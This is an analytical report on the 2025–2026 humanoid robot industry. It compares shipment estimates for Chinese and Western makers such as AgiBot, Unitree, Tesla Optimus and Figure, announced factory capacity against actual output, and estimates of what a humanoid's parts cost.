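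AgiBot's target may cover robots other than humanoids. The Shanghai government's article gives a production figure for "humanoid robots" but a target for "total shipment", and the company's range also includes four-legged robots, now sold through a spin-off called AgiQuad. Industrial models made up about 40 percent of robot dogs shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, and AgiQuad led that segment with nearly 28 percent, according to Yicai Global's *Industrial-Grade Robodogs Make Up 40% of Global Shipments in First Half*.

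Denain and Rivière estimate that world output of quadrupeds was 81,000 in 2025 and doubles every ten months. Output in the first half of 2026 would have been about 40,000 with no growth since 2025, or about 75,000 if the trend held. AgiQuad's share of that output would be roughly 4,500 to 8,500, or 9,000 to 17,000 over a full year at the same rate. If AgiBot also ships another 4,600 humanoids in the fourth quarter, its combined total of humanoids and robot dogs would be between 28,000 and 36,000.

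That is still below the target of 40,000. Adding the 10,000 small robots from PrimeBOT, which some reports treat as an AgiBot subsidiary, would bring the total to between 38,000 and 46,000. AgiBot could perhaps claim to have met its target by counting the robots from all the companies connected with it. It appears unable to reach 40,000 with humanoids alone, and will probably ship fewer than half that many.

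### Unitree

Unitree's main product is the G1, and it also sells the cheaper R1 and the larger H2. Customers mostly buy small fleets for research, teaching and entertainment. Unitree went public in Shanghai in August 2026, becoming the only humanoid maker listed in mainland China. Its prospectus contains the best unit count available for any maker. For 2025, the newsletter Inside China's Machine, as quoted by Modern Robotics & A.I., puts Unitree's humanoid sales at 5,215 robots and the average price at roughly 166,400 yuan. The product of those two figures, 868 million yuan, matches the humanoid revenue that Unitree reported for the year.

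The company's figures for 2025 are over 6,500 robots built, over 5,500 shipped and 5,215 sold. The gap of about 300 between shipments and sales probably consists of robots that were on loan or that reached customers too late to be counted as sales in that year's accounts.

Omdia's estimate of 4,200 is harder to reconcile with these. Definitions can't explain the gap, because Unitree's count is higher even though it excludes wheeled robots. Timing could explain several hundred robots of the difference. Omdia released its report on 8 January 2026, according to CGTN, two weeks before Unitree published its own total. An analyst who finished work in December would have had to guess the last few weeks of a year in which sales were rising quickly. The rest looks like ordinary error in estimating the sales of what was then a private company.

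Estimates for Unitree in the first half of 2026 range from about 5,000 to over 7,000 humanoids, and the company's filings also help to check them. Global Times reports revenue of 1,817 million yuan for the first nine months, including 665 million in the third quarter, which leaves 1,152 million for the first half. At the 2025 average price, 7,000 humanoids would have brought in 1,165 million yuan, more than the company's first-half revenue from all its products, including robot dogs.

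So either the average price has fallen a lot or Counterpoint's number is too high. Humanoids made up about half of Unitree's revenue in 2025. If that share held in early 2026, 7,000 robots would mean an average price of about 82,000 yuan, and IDC's 5,000 would mean about 115,000. The R1 starts at $4,900, so even the larger drop is possible, but the lower shipment estimates would require a smaller change in what people are buying.

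### UBTECH

UBTECH sold 1,079 full-size robots in 2025, an increase of 35,866 percent according to Shenzhen Daily. That increase implies that it sold three in 2024. The company also sold more than 12,700 smaller humanoids in 2025, which Shenzhen Government Online calls "non-embodied" units. None of the main research firms seems to have counted these. Including them would have made UBTECH the world's largest humanoid maker by a wide margin and raised IDC's world total for the year from 18,000 to nearly 31,000.

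UBTECH's Walker S robots go mostly to carmakers and electronics factories. UBTECH said in January 2026 that the Walker S2 was at most half as efficient as a human worker, according to MERICS's *UBTech*. A robot working at half a person's pace can still match one worker's daily output by working two shifts, if it rarely breaks down and nobody has to stand next to it. MERICS considers UBTECH's partnerships with large companies to be pilots so far.

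In the first half of 2026, UBTECH sold 921 full-size humanoids, which brought in 46.5 percent of its revenue. Sales jumped to about 3,200 in the third quarter, and much of the increase seems to have come from its new U1 series of reception robots.

UBTECH could easily ship more than 5,000 humanoids in 2026 and still miss its target, because its guidance of 5,000 robots, up from between 2,000 and 3,000, covers only the Walker S series of factory robots. Another quarter like the third would bring the year's total to over 7,000 humanoids. But if the U1 accounts for all of the recent increase, only about 1,400 of the 4,100 robots shipped by September were other models, and UBTECH would need to deliver around 3,600 Walker S robots in three months to meet the target.

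### Galbot, Leju and newer makers

Galbot, which also started in 2023, shipped over 1,100 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and about 800 in the third quarter. Besides its pharmacy work with Meituan, it runs a nationwide chain of robot-staffed kiosks called Galaxy Space Capsules. In March it announced a successful test on production lines at CATL, the battery maker. Galbot also says its robots have worked in plants owned by Bosch, Siemens, Toyota and Hyundai, but not how many or for how long.

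A Galbot executive told El País that the company had deployed more than 1,200 robots, including some in about 200 stores in nearly 50 Chinese cities. That is far fewer than Galbot has apparently shipped. The Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance credits it with over 1,000 robots in 2025, according to the industry website CNMRA, and adding Counterpoint's figures for 2026 would bring the total to about 2,900. Either the executive's figure was badly out of date, the outside counts are too high, or more than half of the robots shipped were not yet "deployed" in the company's sense of the word.

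Estimates of Leju's shipments vary more than those for any other leading maker. For 2025, Omdia put them between 150 and 500, Counterpoint's share of about 5 percent implies roughly 800, and the alliance reported over 2,000. Counterpoint then counted 650 in the first half of 2026. The alliance probably counted orders or robots built, because otherwise Leju's sales would have fallen by about a third from their average half-year level in 2025 while the world market grew severalfold. Leju's main model, the Kuavo, goes largely to centres that record training data, so its sales depend heavily on how many such centres open. Leju suspended its stock-market listing on 30 September.

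Booster Robotics replaced Leju in Counterpoint's top five in the third quarter, with about 850 robots for developers, teaching and robot competitions. IDC's report on the first half of the year, as described in *机构称中国机器人全球出货量占比超七成，上半年智元出货量超宇树* (胡, 2026), lists Booster immediately after AgiBot and Unitree and ahead of UBTECH, so IDC may have ranked it higher than Counterpoint did. Counterpoint's ranking for the same months puts Booster below Leju, which had 650 robots. This difference is probably one source of the large disagreement between the two firms about smaller makers. The alliance credits Noetix with over 1,000 robots in 2025, and EngineAI and Robotera with over 500 each. The carmaker XPeng plans to put its IRON humanoid in its own showrooms in early 2027 before selling it to the public.

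### What drives the volume

AgiBot took more than two years to build its first 5,000 robots and six months to build the next 10,000. Zhan Kun, who runs its supply chain, credits suppliers that already had experience with mass production. About 60 percent of the suppliers AgiBot added in 2025 were publicly listed or came from the car industry. Car-parts firms can make more joints and frames without first learning mass production. Morgan Stanley estimates that local parts help make Chinese humanoids at least 20 percent cheaper than foreign ones on average.

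Government support lowers the cost of starting and running a robot company. Beijing has made "embodied AI" (AI that controls a physical machine) a priority for the next five years. It has told local governments to subsidise startups with land and offices, and told banks to lend to them on favourable terms, according to Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again*.

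The state is also a large customer. Morgan Stanley found that China's humanoid makers received orders worth more than 2 billion yuan ($295 million) in 2025, many of them from state-owned companies that wanted robots for power plants, data centres or entertainment. IDC put worldwide humanoid revenue that year at about $440 million, according to CGTN. An order may take more than a year to fill, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but state buyers matter a great deal in a market this small.

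Some of these purchases are for public data-collection centres, where people guide robots through tasks to record training data. IDC says government construction of these centres is still an important source of shipments. The centres may well be a sensible investment, since a lack of training data is one of the main things holding humanoids back. But their demand depends on the hope that robots will become useful later, and a city that has equipped its centre has no obvious reason to buy another hundred robots.

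Schools are another source of demand. According to IDC, sales for research and teaching have spread from universities to vocational colleges and to AI lessons in primary and secondary schools. Most of these buyers want to study the robot, so it doesn't have to do any job well.

AgiBot supports event rental through SHAREBOT, a service that rents robots to customers. Renting makes it cheap for a shop or hotel to try a humanoid for a day. Shipments to rental firms run ahead of final demand, because the firms have to buy their fleets before they know how many bookings they will get.

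The share of Chinese humanoids that are exported seems to have fallen. The alliance estimated that about 30 percent went abroad in 2025. IDC's figures for the first half of 2026 imply about 18 percent, since 95 percent of robots came from Chinese companies and 78 percent went to Chinese customers. The two sources may count differently, but a decline would fit the growth of state and rental demand in China. From 29 December 2026, Chinese makers will need export licences for large legged robots, robot joints and robot software.

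### Has production outrun demand?

In 2025 the Chinese government publicly warned of a possible bubble in the industry because commercial use was lagging (Chan, 2026, *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year*). The industry ministry counted more than 140 humanoid makers and more than 330 models that year.

Chinese companies shipped 14,400 humanoids in 2025, according to the state news agency Xinhua. AgiBot and Unitree supplied over 10,000 of them, which left about 4,000 for everyone else, or roughly 30 robots per company. Across all 330 models, average sales were fewer than 45 units. A market of that size probably doesn't need so many designs, so much of the development work was likely duplicated. Few of the companies can have sold enough robots to pay for developing one.

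Production can exceed demand if makers build robots that nobody buys, or if customers buy robots that then do little useful work. There isn't much sign of unsold robots at the two largest makers. Unitree built about 1,300 more humanoids in 2025 than it sold. That is a fifth of its output, but only about five weeks of sales at the 2026 rate Counterpoint reports. AgiBot had built 20,000 robots by September, and estimates of its shipments since the start of 2025 total about 19,500.

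Smaller makers may have more trouble filling their capacity. Matrix Robotics, a Shanghai startup that sells a $99,000 humanoid, had about 1,000 orders in mid-2026 and had built a few hundred robots. It said it could deliver 5,000 within the year if the orders came. Without more orders, most of that capacity would go unused, even if the company had no unsold robots.

There is much better evidence that buyers get little work out of the robots. By IDC's count, most still go to laboratories, classrooms, stages and government data centres. Chibo Tang, an investor at Gobi Partners, told Chan that the uses were "still so limited" and that companies could not really reach mass production without more demand. By September the trade publication DIGITIMES was arguing, in *China's humanoid robot race* (Li, 2026), that Chinese firms had shown they could build humanoids at scale and now had to show that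 the robots could work reliably and cheaply enough to be worthwhile.

AgiBot accepts part of this criticism. Zhan said the main obstacle to wider sales was finding more uses that pay for themselves, rather than manufacturing capacity. He also named chip supply as a problem. AgiBot disagrees with the critics about how soon the uses will arrive. Yao expects large-scale deployment in factories in 2026 and 2027, and the company told Global Times that its shipments showed it could deploy robots effectively as well as build them.

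Shipments alone can't show that the robots are worth buying. Repeat orders from factories would be much stronger evidence, especially from private companies spending their own money. The 1,000 or more AgiBot robots in factories are some evidence, if most of them do regular production work. Other makers argue that costs will fall as production rises, making uses that lose money today profitable. They may be right, but cheaper hardware doesn't help much if a robot is too slow or needs constant supervision.

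Eric Guo, the founder of AI² Robotics, has nearly the opposite view from DIGITIMES. He says that mass production of robots is "still at the very early stage" and that collecting enough varied training data could take years. On this view, the industry's main problem is too little data rather than too many factories. Under either view, buyers would have few jobs to give the robots for the next year or two.

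Investors may have become more cautious. Funding for the sector fell from a peak of 35.4 billion yuan in June 2026 to 8.7 billion in October, according to the business magazine Caixin, but a few large deals can dominate a month's total, so two months don't establish a trend. Unitree's shares were issued at 150.80 yuan, reached 1,100 on the first day of trading and were at 405 in mid-October. On 1 December they stood at 745.70, still almost five times the issue price.

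The consultancy GGII expects at least 15 percent of Chinese humanoid makers to fail or be bought within three years. China has between 140 and 200 makers, so 15 percent would be 20 to 30 companies. Output might barely change, because the top five already ship about 85 percent of the world's humanoids. A sharp cut in state purchases or a glut of robots for hire would do more damage, because it would hit the companies that build most of the robots.

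## Makers outside China

Humanoid makers outside China shipped a total of fewer than 600 robots in the first half of 2026 by one count, and about 1,250 by another. The lower figure follows from TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026), which reports Smart Analytics Global's total of 19,100. The higher figure follows from IDC's finding, reported by Koetsier, that Chinese companies supplied 95 percent of nearly 25,000 robots. Tesla may now build 600 robots in two weeks or less, but few of them seem to appear in any shipment count because Tesla keeps them.

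### Optimus: targets and output

Tesla unveiled Optimus, a two-legged humanoid, in 2022. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, has announced production dates for it ever since.

| Date of statement | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Ready for production by 2023 | Missed |
| Before 2025 | "Low production" in 2025, "high production" in 2026 | Hundreds built in 2025 |
| For 2025 | 5,000 robots that year | Hundreds built |
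| January 2026 | Show the third version by the end of March | Not shown by late September |
| January 2026 | Start production before the end of 2026 | Tesla reported a start in October |
| By July 2026 | 50,000 to 100,000 robots in 2026 | Out of reach |
| By September 2026 | A line able to make over 1,000 a week by the end of the year | Several hundred a week in August |
| December 2026 | Large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027 | – |

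The earliest target comes from New Market Pitch's *Tesla Optimus Deployment Tracker (2026)* (2026), and the "low" and "high" production dates come from Fortune (2026). Tesla's internal goal for 2025 was 5,000 robots, but Quartz reported that the company was still in the "hundreds" when it should have been approaching that number. In January 2026 Musk admitted that none of the robots in Tesla's factories was doing useful work. Electrek reported that several hundred were there to learn.

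On the same January earnings call, Tesla announced that it would stop making the Model S and Model X and turn their lines in Fremont, California, into an Optimus factory. According to MarketBeat (2026), the goal was one million robots a year, but executives warned of a "stretched S-curve", a long, slow start before output climbs. Musk expected the early rate to be "agonizingly slow". Tesla built its last Model S and X in early May. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* that Tesla moved workers and engineers from those cars to the robot program, along with dozens more from the Model Y.

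The best evidence on output is The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins*, published in September. It reports that Tesla built a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter, during small-batch testing, and several hundred a week in August. These figures come from unnamed sources, and Tesla has not published its own rate.

Tesla has committed to little in writing about how many robots it can make. Its quarterly updates include a table of each factory's annual capacity. The July table listed the Fremont and Texas robot lines as "Construction", with a dash where the Model 3 and Model Y lines have numbers in the hundreds of thousands. The October update changed Fremont's status to "Early Ramp" and said production had started, but still gave no capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026).

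Before Tesla counted the factory as open, it was apparently already building hundreds of robots a week. The August robots probably came from a test line. Tesla sent some of its Model S and X staff to such a line, according to 卜's *报道：特斯拉Optimus机器人产能已提升10倍，目标年底周产千台*, a detailed Chinese account of The Information's report.

A rough estimate for 2026 assumes that "a few dozen" means 30 to 50 and "several hundred" means 300 to 500. If the weekly rate stayed at its August level, Tesla would finish the year with about 8,000 to 13,000 robots. If it rose steadily to 1,000 a week by the end of December, the total would be about 14,000 to 17,000, still only about a third of the lower end of the 50,000 to 100,000 target.

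Beyond 2026, managers eventually aim to build about 20,000 robots a week, or one million a year, which is at least 40 times the August rate. EconoTimes' *Tesla's Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026) does not say what rate would count as "large-scale". If Musk meant 20,000 a week, and Tesla reaches 1,000 a week at the end of 2026, output would have to double roughly every three months throughout 2027. Tesla also plans a factory in Austin for a fourth version of the robot, where it aims to build ten million a year, according to Statementdog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

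In 2017 Musk wanted Tesla to make 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by December, and the company reached that rate about six months late, after what he called "production hell". So a missed date for its Optimus robots doesn't mean that Tesla will never mass-produce them. But a car company can buy wheels, mirrors and windshields from firms that already make them. On the July 2026 earnings call, according to a transcript from AllMind, Musk said that for Optimus "there is no supply chain" and that it would be the hardest product Tesla had ever had to scale.

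### Hands, suppliers and software

The hands cause the most trouble on the production line. The hands and forearms contain more than 100 screws and other small parts, which workers still install manually. The touch sensors are also unreliable. Tesla's solution is to put them in a "sensing glove" that a technician can replace without replacing the whole hand. Tesla plans to put the glove into production robots in 2027.

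Tesla could fit the screws by hand with few workers by the standards of a car factory. If each part took 30 seconds, 100 of them would take 50 minutes per robot, so at 20,000 robots a week the job would need about 420 people on 40-hour weeks. Faults are harder to deal with. At several stations, including those for hands and joints, the fixtures don't always position parts accurately. Robot parts are much smaller than car parts and leave less room for error, so more robots need repairs after they come off the line. Some of the new automated equipment also doesn't run steadily at high speed.

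According to 卜, some suppliers can make good parts for prototypes and small batches but cannot keep the quality consistent in larger volumes. Tesla depends on outside firms for motors and precision gears, and much of that production is in China. The company is testing new suppliers and offering some existing ones larger orders if they build factories outside China.

Tesla's robots can't do much yet outside the tasks they have been trained on. Their behaviour in unfamiliar situations is hard to predict, and learning even a basic task takes days. Tesla is trying to build a library of simple movements that the robots can combine, so that engineers don't have to start again for each job. The company has more than 500,000 hours of training data and wants to double that by the end of 2026. Much of the new data will come from people in Colorado, Arizona and Florida who wear helmet cameras while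 doing ordinary tasks.

It isn't obvious why Tesla needs several hundred new robots a week if people with cameras can record much of the data. One plausible reason is that Tesla can only find the problems with its production line by building robots on it. The robots may not be used for long. In January, Tesla described the third version as its "first design meant for mass production", according to Electrek. By September, the company planned to sell a later version that has to pass stricter tests of durability and reliability.

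When Tesla starts offering robots to other companies, it intends to lease them at first. Leasing would let it take the robots back for upgrades and collect data from customers' buildings. Its shortlist of possible customers consists mostly of firms whose factories and warehouses resemble its own.

### Why Optimus is missing from the shipment tables

Shipment tables cover deliveries to customers, but Tesla keeps most of its robots for testing, training and data collection, some of them at its Palo Alto offices. The robots in its factories do specific tasks in closely supervised areas. A research firm could count a robot moved between Tesla buildings as installed, but would have difficulty counting it as shipped.

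Counterpoint Research's reports fit this explanation. For 2025, the firm counted installations and put Tesla fifth, with nearly 5 percent of 16,000 robots, or just under 800. In 2026 it switched to counting shipments, and Tesla dropped out of the top five. Galbot took fifth place in the third quarter with about 800 robots, based on the shares Infox.ru reported. If Tesla built 300 to 500 robots a week in August and September, it made between 2,600 and 4,400 in those two months alone, and it would have ranked at least fourth had Counterpoint counted them.

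Estimates for 2025 disagree too. Fortune reported Omdia's figure as a few hundred or fewer. A chart on Voronoi, based on data from the news outlet Rest of World, gives about 150 each for Tesla, Figure and Agility. Because these three numbers are round and identical, they look more like a shared guess than separate counts. Counterpoint's 800 could be right if it includes most of the robots Tesla built that year, since "hundreds" could mean 800 as easily as 200. The lower figures might be better estimates of how many robots left the development teams.

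The disagreement has little effect on the 2025 count, because 650 robots are only about 4 percent of Counterpoint's world total. Adding Tesla's robots to Counterpoint's figure for the third quarter of 2026, however, would raise it by roughly 16 to 27 percent. AgiBot shipped about 4,600 humanoids in that quarter, or roughly 350 a week, and Tesla may have been building them at about the same rate in August.

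Tesla compares even better if only full-size robots are counted. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan, cited by EconoTimes, found that buyers worldwide took 36,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, including small, wheeled and pre-programmed models. Only 6,000 were full-size machines with what the firm calls embodied intelligence. That is about 230 a week from all makers, a lower rate than Tesla alone seems to have reached in August. An estimate of how many adult-sized humanoids exist should therefore add Tesla's output to the shipment totals, but a count of the humanoids customers have chosen to buy should not.

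### Figure AI

Figure AI, a Californian startup, announced its BotQ factory in March 2025 and said the first production line could make up to 12,000 humanoids a year. It aimed to make 100,000 robots over four years.

In late August 2026, 钛媒体's *特斯拉的产线还未投产，Figure已交付350台机器人* reported that Figure had delivered 350 robots. That is about 3 percent of what BotQ's first line could make in a year. Even if Figure delivered all 350 between January and August, the yearly rate would be a little over 500.

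It is also unclear how many of the 350 robots went to customers. Figure needs many robots to train and test its software, and a company can call a robot delivered when its factory hands it to another department. If outside customers had received most of the 350 by the end of June, Figure would account for more than half of the robots from non-Chinese makers in Smart Analytics Global's count.

Figure's best-documented customer is BMW. At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, Figure's previous model placed sheet-metal parts in a fixture for welding. The robots worked for more than 1,250 hours and helped to produce 30,000 cars, according to New Market Pitch. One person working 40 hours a week would need about seven months to work that many hours. This is stronger evidence of factory work than Tesla has offered, because the robots did a real production task at another company's plant, though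 they did only one task.

### Agility Robotics

Agility Robotics sells Digit, a two-legged robot that mostly carries plastic bins between shelves, carts and conveyor belts. In September 2023, Agility announced RoboFab, a factory in Salem, Oregon, with a capacity of 10,000 robots a year. The company expected to make hundreds in the first year and reach full capacity later.

Three years on, the factory is still producing far below its capacity of 10,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière estimate output at 150 to 500 robots a year, or 1.5 to 5 percent of capacity, and Voronoi's figure for 2025 is about 150. The limit was probably always orders rather than the building, since a company with orders for 200 robots has no reason to hire staff and buy parts for 10,000.

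Agility has customers who pay for its robots' work. The logistics company GXO has used Digit at a warehouse near Atlanta since June 2024, under a contract to pay for the robots as a service. Other customers include the German parts maker Schaeffler and Toyota's Canadian factories, and Amazon has tested the robot. In November 2025 Agility announced that Digit had moved 100,000 totes at the GXO site. That averages roughly 280 totes a day over about 360 weekdays. A person moving two totes a minute would move that day's total in under two and a half hours. The GXO contract shows that a warehouse will pay for a humanoid over a long period, but not that the humanoid replaces a full-time worker.

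Toyota may become a much larger buyer. Infox.ru reported in December that the company plans to put 400,000 humanoids to work at its sites around the world, slightly more than the number of people it employs. That is more than ten times the number shipped worldwide in the first nine months of 2026. The report named no supplier or completion date, and the plan deserves considerable caution until Toyota places an order.

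### 1X and Apptronik

1X, which started in Norway and is now based in California, is the main Western company trying to sell humanoids to households. It opened orders for NEO, a light robot with a soft fabric covering, in October 2025 and promised the first American deliveries for 2026. NEO can do some chores by itself. For others, a 1X employee controls it remotely while watching through its cameras, if the owner agrees.

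The company aims to build 10,000 NEOs in the first year at its factory in Hayward, California. It also has an agreement with EQT, a Swedish investment firm and one of its backers, to supply up to 10,000 robots to companies EQT owns between 2026 and 2030. Each of those companies still has to decide whether to take any. Even if they took all 10,000, that would average only 2,000 a year, so most of the Hayward factory's output would have to go to households or other buyers.

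If makers outside China shipped at most about 1,250 humanoids in the first half of 2026, as the world totals imply, 1X shipped fewer than that, since Figure and Agility also shipped some. 1X would have to deliver much faster in its second half-year of deliveries to get near 10,000.

Apptronik, in Austin, Texas, makes Apollo, an adult-sized humanoid for factories and warehouses. Mercedes-Benz and GXO have tested it. In February 2025 Apptronik chose Jabil, a large contract manufacturer, to build the robot, and Jabil agreed to try Apollo in its own factories. The companies did not give a yearly production capacity.

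Jabil, a contract manufacturer, already has buildings, staff and buyers of electronic parts, so a small company like Apptronik doesn't have to pay for a factory that might stand mostly empty, as RoboFab does. But Apptronik's engineers are further from the production line when something goes wrong, which will happen often at first if Tesla's experience with hands is typical. The same limit applies to Apptronik as to 1X, so its shipments in early 2026 were at most in the hundreds and possibly much lower.

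### Boston Dynamics and Hyundai

Boston Dynamics spent more than a decade developing Atlas, a research humanoid famous for its acrobatics, before it had a version for sale. It showed the production model, an electric robot for industrial work, in January 2026. Hyundai Motor Group, the South Korean carmaker that owns most of the company, announced plans for an American factory able to make 30,000 robots a year by 2028. That number may include Boston Dynamics' other robots.

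Boston Dynamics said in January that it had already committed all of its 2026 Atlas robots to a robotics centre run by its owner, Hyundai, and to Google DeepMind, which develops AI models for robots. It did not say how many there were, but the number is probably small, since the owner and one other organisation are taking all of them.

Hyundai's schedule is slower than Tesla's. Hyundai plans to use Atlas at its car plant near Savannah, Georgia, from 2028, first to put parts in the right order for assembly. If the robots prove safe and useful in that simpler job, they would start assembly work in 2030. The group has also said it will buy tens of thousands of Boston Dynamics robots over several years.

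Hyundai has many plants, so it can promise Boston Dynamics, its robot subsidiary, enough orders to justify a large production line. RoboFab lacked that kind of demand. Research firms will have to decide how to count purchases within one corporate group. They will probably include Boston Dynamics' robots in their shipment tables, even though they leave out Tesla's, because Boston Dynamics is a separate company that bills Hyundai. Two carmakers could therefore put the same number of robots in their own factories and have very different market shares.

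### Mobile manipulators for warehouses

Boston Dynamics already sells many more warehouse robots than one would guess from its Atlas numbers. Stretch, its one-armed truck unloader, has been on the market since 2022, and its customers include the clothing chains H&M and Gap and the shipping company Maersk. In May 2025 the logistics group DHL signed a memorandum of understanding for 1,000 more Stretch robots. A memorandum is less binding than an order, but DHL had been using the robot since 2023.

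Pickle Robot, near Boston, sells a competing truck unloader that puts a standard industrial arm on a driving base. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that UPS would spend $120 million on 400 of them, with deliveries starting in late 2026 and continuing in 2027. That is $300,000 per robot, more than ten times the price analysts assume for a Unitree G1.

The two agreements cover 1,400 robots, more than all the humanoids that non-Chinese makers shipped in the first half of 2026, even by IDC's count. This comparison somewhat overstates the mobile manipulators' lead, because DHL and UPS will take delivery over several years. Still, unlike most buyers of humanoids, both are large companies with a specific job for the robots.

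Brightpick's Autopicker drives along warehouse aisles and picks items from storage bins for customers' orders with its arm. Dexterity, a Californian company, makes Mech, which has two arms on a large wheeled base and loads boxes into trucks. Mech is close to the borderline between a mobile manipulator and a wheeled humanoid. It has the torso and two arms that market researchers usually require, but few people would say it looks human. If research firms counted machines like Mech as humanoids, the share of humanoids made outside China would rise slightly.

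Truck unloading suits single-purpose machines because the floor is flat, the boxes are heavy and the task is nearly the same all day. Legs and fingers would add cost but little benefit. The market for humanoids in American and European warehouses is therefore mostly work that single-purpose machines can't do, such as carrying totes between several kinds of equipment in a building designed for people.

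### Announced capacity against output

The percentages below are for makers at different stages. Tesla's million is an eventual goal, while Agility designed an existing building for 10,000. The Tesla percentage is based on reading "several hundred" as 300 to 500 robots and assuming the August rate lasts a full year. Figure's 350 is a running total, so its percentage would be slightly higher or lower as a yearly rate, depending on when deliveries began.

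| Maker and factory | Announced capacity per year | Latest known output | Output as a share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, Fremont | 1,000,000, no firm date | Several hundred a week in August 2026, or about 16,000 to 26,000 a year | About 2% |
| Tesla, Austin | 10,000,000, no firm date | None, under construction in July 2026 | 0% |
| Figure, BotQ | 12,000, announced March 2025 | 350 delivered by August 2026 | About 3% |
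| Agility, RoboFab | 10,000, announced September 2023 | 150 to 500 a year | 1.5% to 5% |
| 1X, Hayward | 10,000 in the first year | – | – |
| Apptronik, with Jabil | – | – | – |
| Boston Dynamics and Hyundai | 30,000 by 2028, robot types unstated | – | – |

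## What the parts of a humanoid cost

Estimates of what the parts of one humanoid cost today range from about $9,000 to $150,000. Much of the spread arises because analysts price different robots and assume different suppliers and order sizes. Some comes from old figures repeated without their dates, and from reports that confuse the cost of the parts with the cost of a finished robot.

### How an analyst builds a bill of materials

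An analyst first lists every part in the robot, then finds out what a supplier would charge for each one at a chosen order size. The BOM is the sum:

BOM = sum over all parts of (number in the robot × supplier's price at the assumed volume)

Knuhtsen and colleagues priced the parts of a real machine, the Unitree G1. They examined its design, talked to manufacturers of every component and checked prices with several buyers and sellers. Bank of America's analysts priced a "typical" humanoid that no company sells. According to Bank of America Institute's *Humanoid robots 101* (2025), it has 16 rotary actuators with strain wave gearboxes, 14 linear actuators with planetary roller screws, hands with six degrees of freedom, one depth camera and one lidar.

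An arm shows how the sum works. Bank of America Institute's *Physical AI, part 2* (2026) forecasts a BOM of just under $17,000 in 2030, with 24 percent going to rotary actuators, 27 percent to linear actuators and 19 percent to hands. If the robot still has 16 rotary actuators, each one costs 24 percent of $17,000 divided by 16, or $255. The same method gives $328 for a linear actuator and $1,615 for a hand. Suppose that an arm has four rotary joints and three linear ones:

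| Part | Number | Price each | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary actuator | 4 | $255 | $1,020 |
| Linear actuator | 3 | $328 | $984 |
| Hand | 1 | $1,615 | $1,615 |
| Arm, without frame and wiring | | | $3,619 |

The hand makes up 45 percent of the total. The example probably overstates the cost of the joints, since it uses an average price and an arm needs weaker motors than a leg. At the bank's 2025 total of $35,000, an arm with the same parts and the same cost shares would cost about $7,450.

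Outsiders can rarely check a list like this. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that humanoids have no standardised bill of materials and that good data on the supply chain is scarce. One exception is Menlo, which publishes the full parts list of its open-design humanoid, Asimov 1.

Denain and Rivière also compiled a parts list, with the number of each component per robot and the world's yearly output of it. The list can be used to check the bank's quantities, but not its prices. They count six planetary and four cycloidal reducers per humanoid. They also estimate that the world's yearly output of 12 million strain wave gears would be enough for a million robots, which implies 12 each, for a total of 22 reducers per robot. The bank's robot has 16 reducers, plus 14 joints moved by screws. The two robots are roughly similar in complexity, so the bank's joint count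 looks reasonable.

### The main estimates

Bank of America's figure of $35,000 for 2025 assumes that the maker buys Chinese parts wherever possible. The bank first gave the figure as a forecast in March 2025 and repeated it a year later as its estimate for 2025, so the later figure doesn't independently confirm the earlier one.

The bank's forecast of under $17,000 by 2030 depends on better component design and a large rise in production. The bank expects makers to ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030, both well above Smart Analytics Global's forecasts for those years. If volume is the main thing that lowers prices, the bank's robot will probably reach $17,000 somewhat after 2030.

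Bank of America Institute also puts the cost of pilot-stage robots at $90,000 to $100,000. *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes these robots as Western-built, but the institute specifies only their stage of development. Avoiding Chinese suppliers doesn't fully explain the high cost of Western pilot robots, because many of them contain Chinese parts.

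*Understanding the Costs Behind Tesla's Humanoid Robot Optimus* (Miller, 2026) reports a bill of materials of about $55,000 for Tesla's Optimus Gen 2, which matches a figure usually credited to Morgan Stanley. Bank of America put the robot at $50,000 to $60,000 in March 2025, according to OODA Loop's *World to host 3 billion humanoid robots by 2060*.

The newer Optimus V3 doesn't seem to be cheaper. Counterpoint Research's *Tesla to Leverage EV Experience and Chinese Partners to Ace Humanoids Market* estimates that Tesla spends more than $60,000 to manufacture each one in the second half of 2026. The parts account for only some of that. Tesla aims for a unit cost below $20,000, at least two thirds less, when it makes more than a million robots a year.

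Morgan Stanley's best-known comparison, using 2025 figures, puts the parts of a humanoid at about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and nearly $130,000 without them, according to the investment newsletter *Humanoid Buy #2* (Trader Joe, 2026). The bank's *Humanoids* (2025) gives a much higher cost of around $200,000 for one humanoid in high-income countries in 2024, falling to $150,000 by 2028 and $50,000 by 2050. These figures are the cost of a whole robot to its buyer, not a bill of materials.

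The investment bank William Blair gives the highest average estimate. In *Race to Infinite Labor*, Sparenblek, Dorsheimer and colleagues (2026) estimate that the parts for a typical humanoid cost roughly $100,000, and expect this to fall to between $20,000 and $30,000 once a maker builds more than 10,000 of one model a year. Apptronik is aiming for parts costs below $50,000 for Apollo, according to Sacra's *Apollo bill of materials under $50k*.

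Articles about humanoids still often cite a Goldman Sachs estimate from early 2024. According to eWeek's *How Much Does a Humanoid Robot Cost?*, the bank found that the cost of making a humanoid had fallen from a range of $50,000 to $250,000 to a range of $30,000 to $150,000. Both ends of the range fell by 40 percent, which matches the fall in material costs given in Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026). In April 2026, McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* put the typical bill of materials at $30,000 to $150,000, the same range Goldman had published two years earlier. It seems more likely that the old range is still being repeated than that costs stayed the same at both ends.

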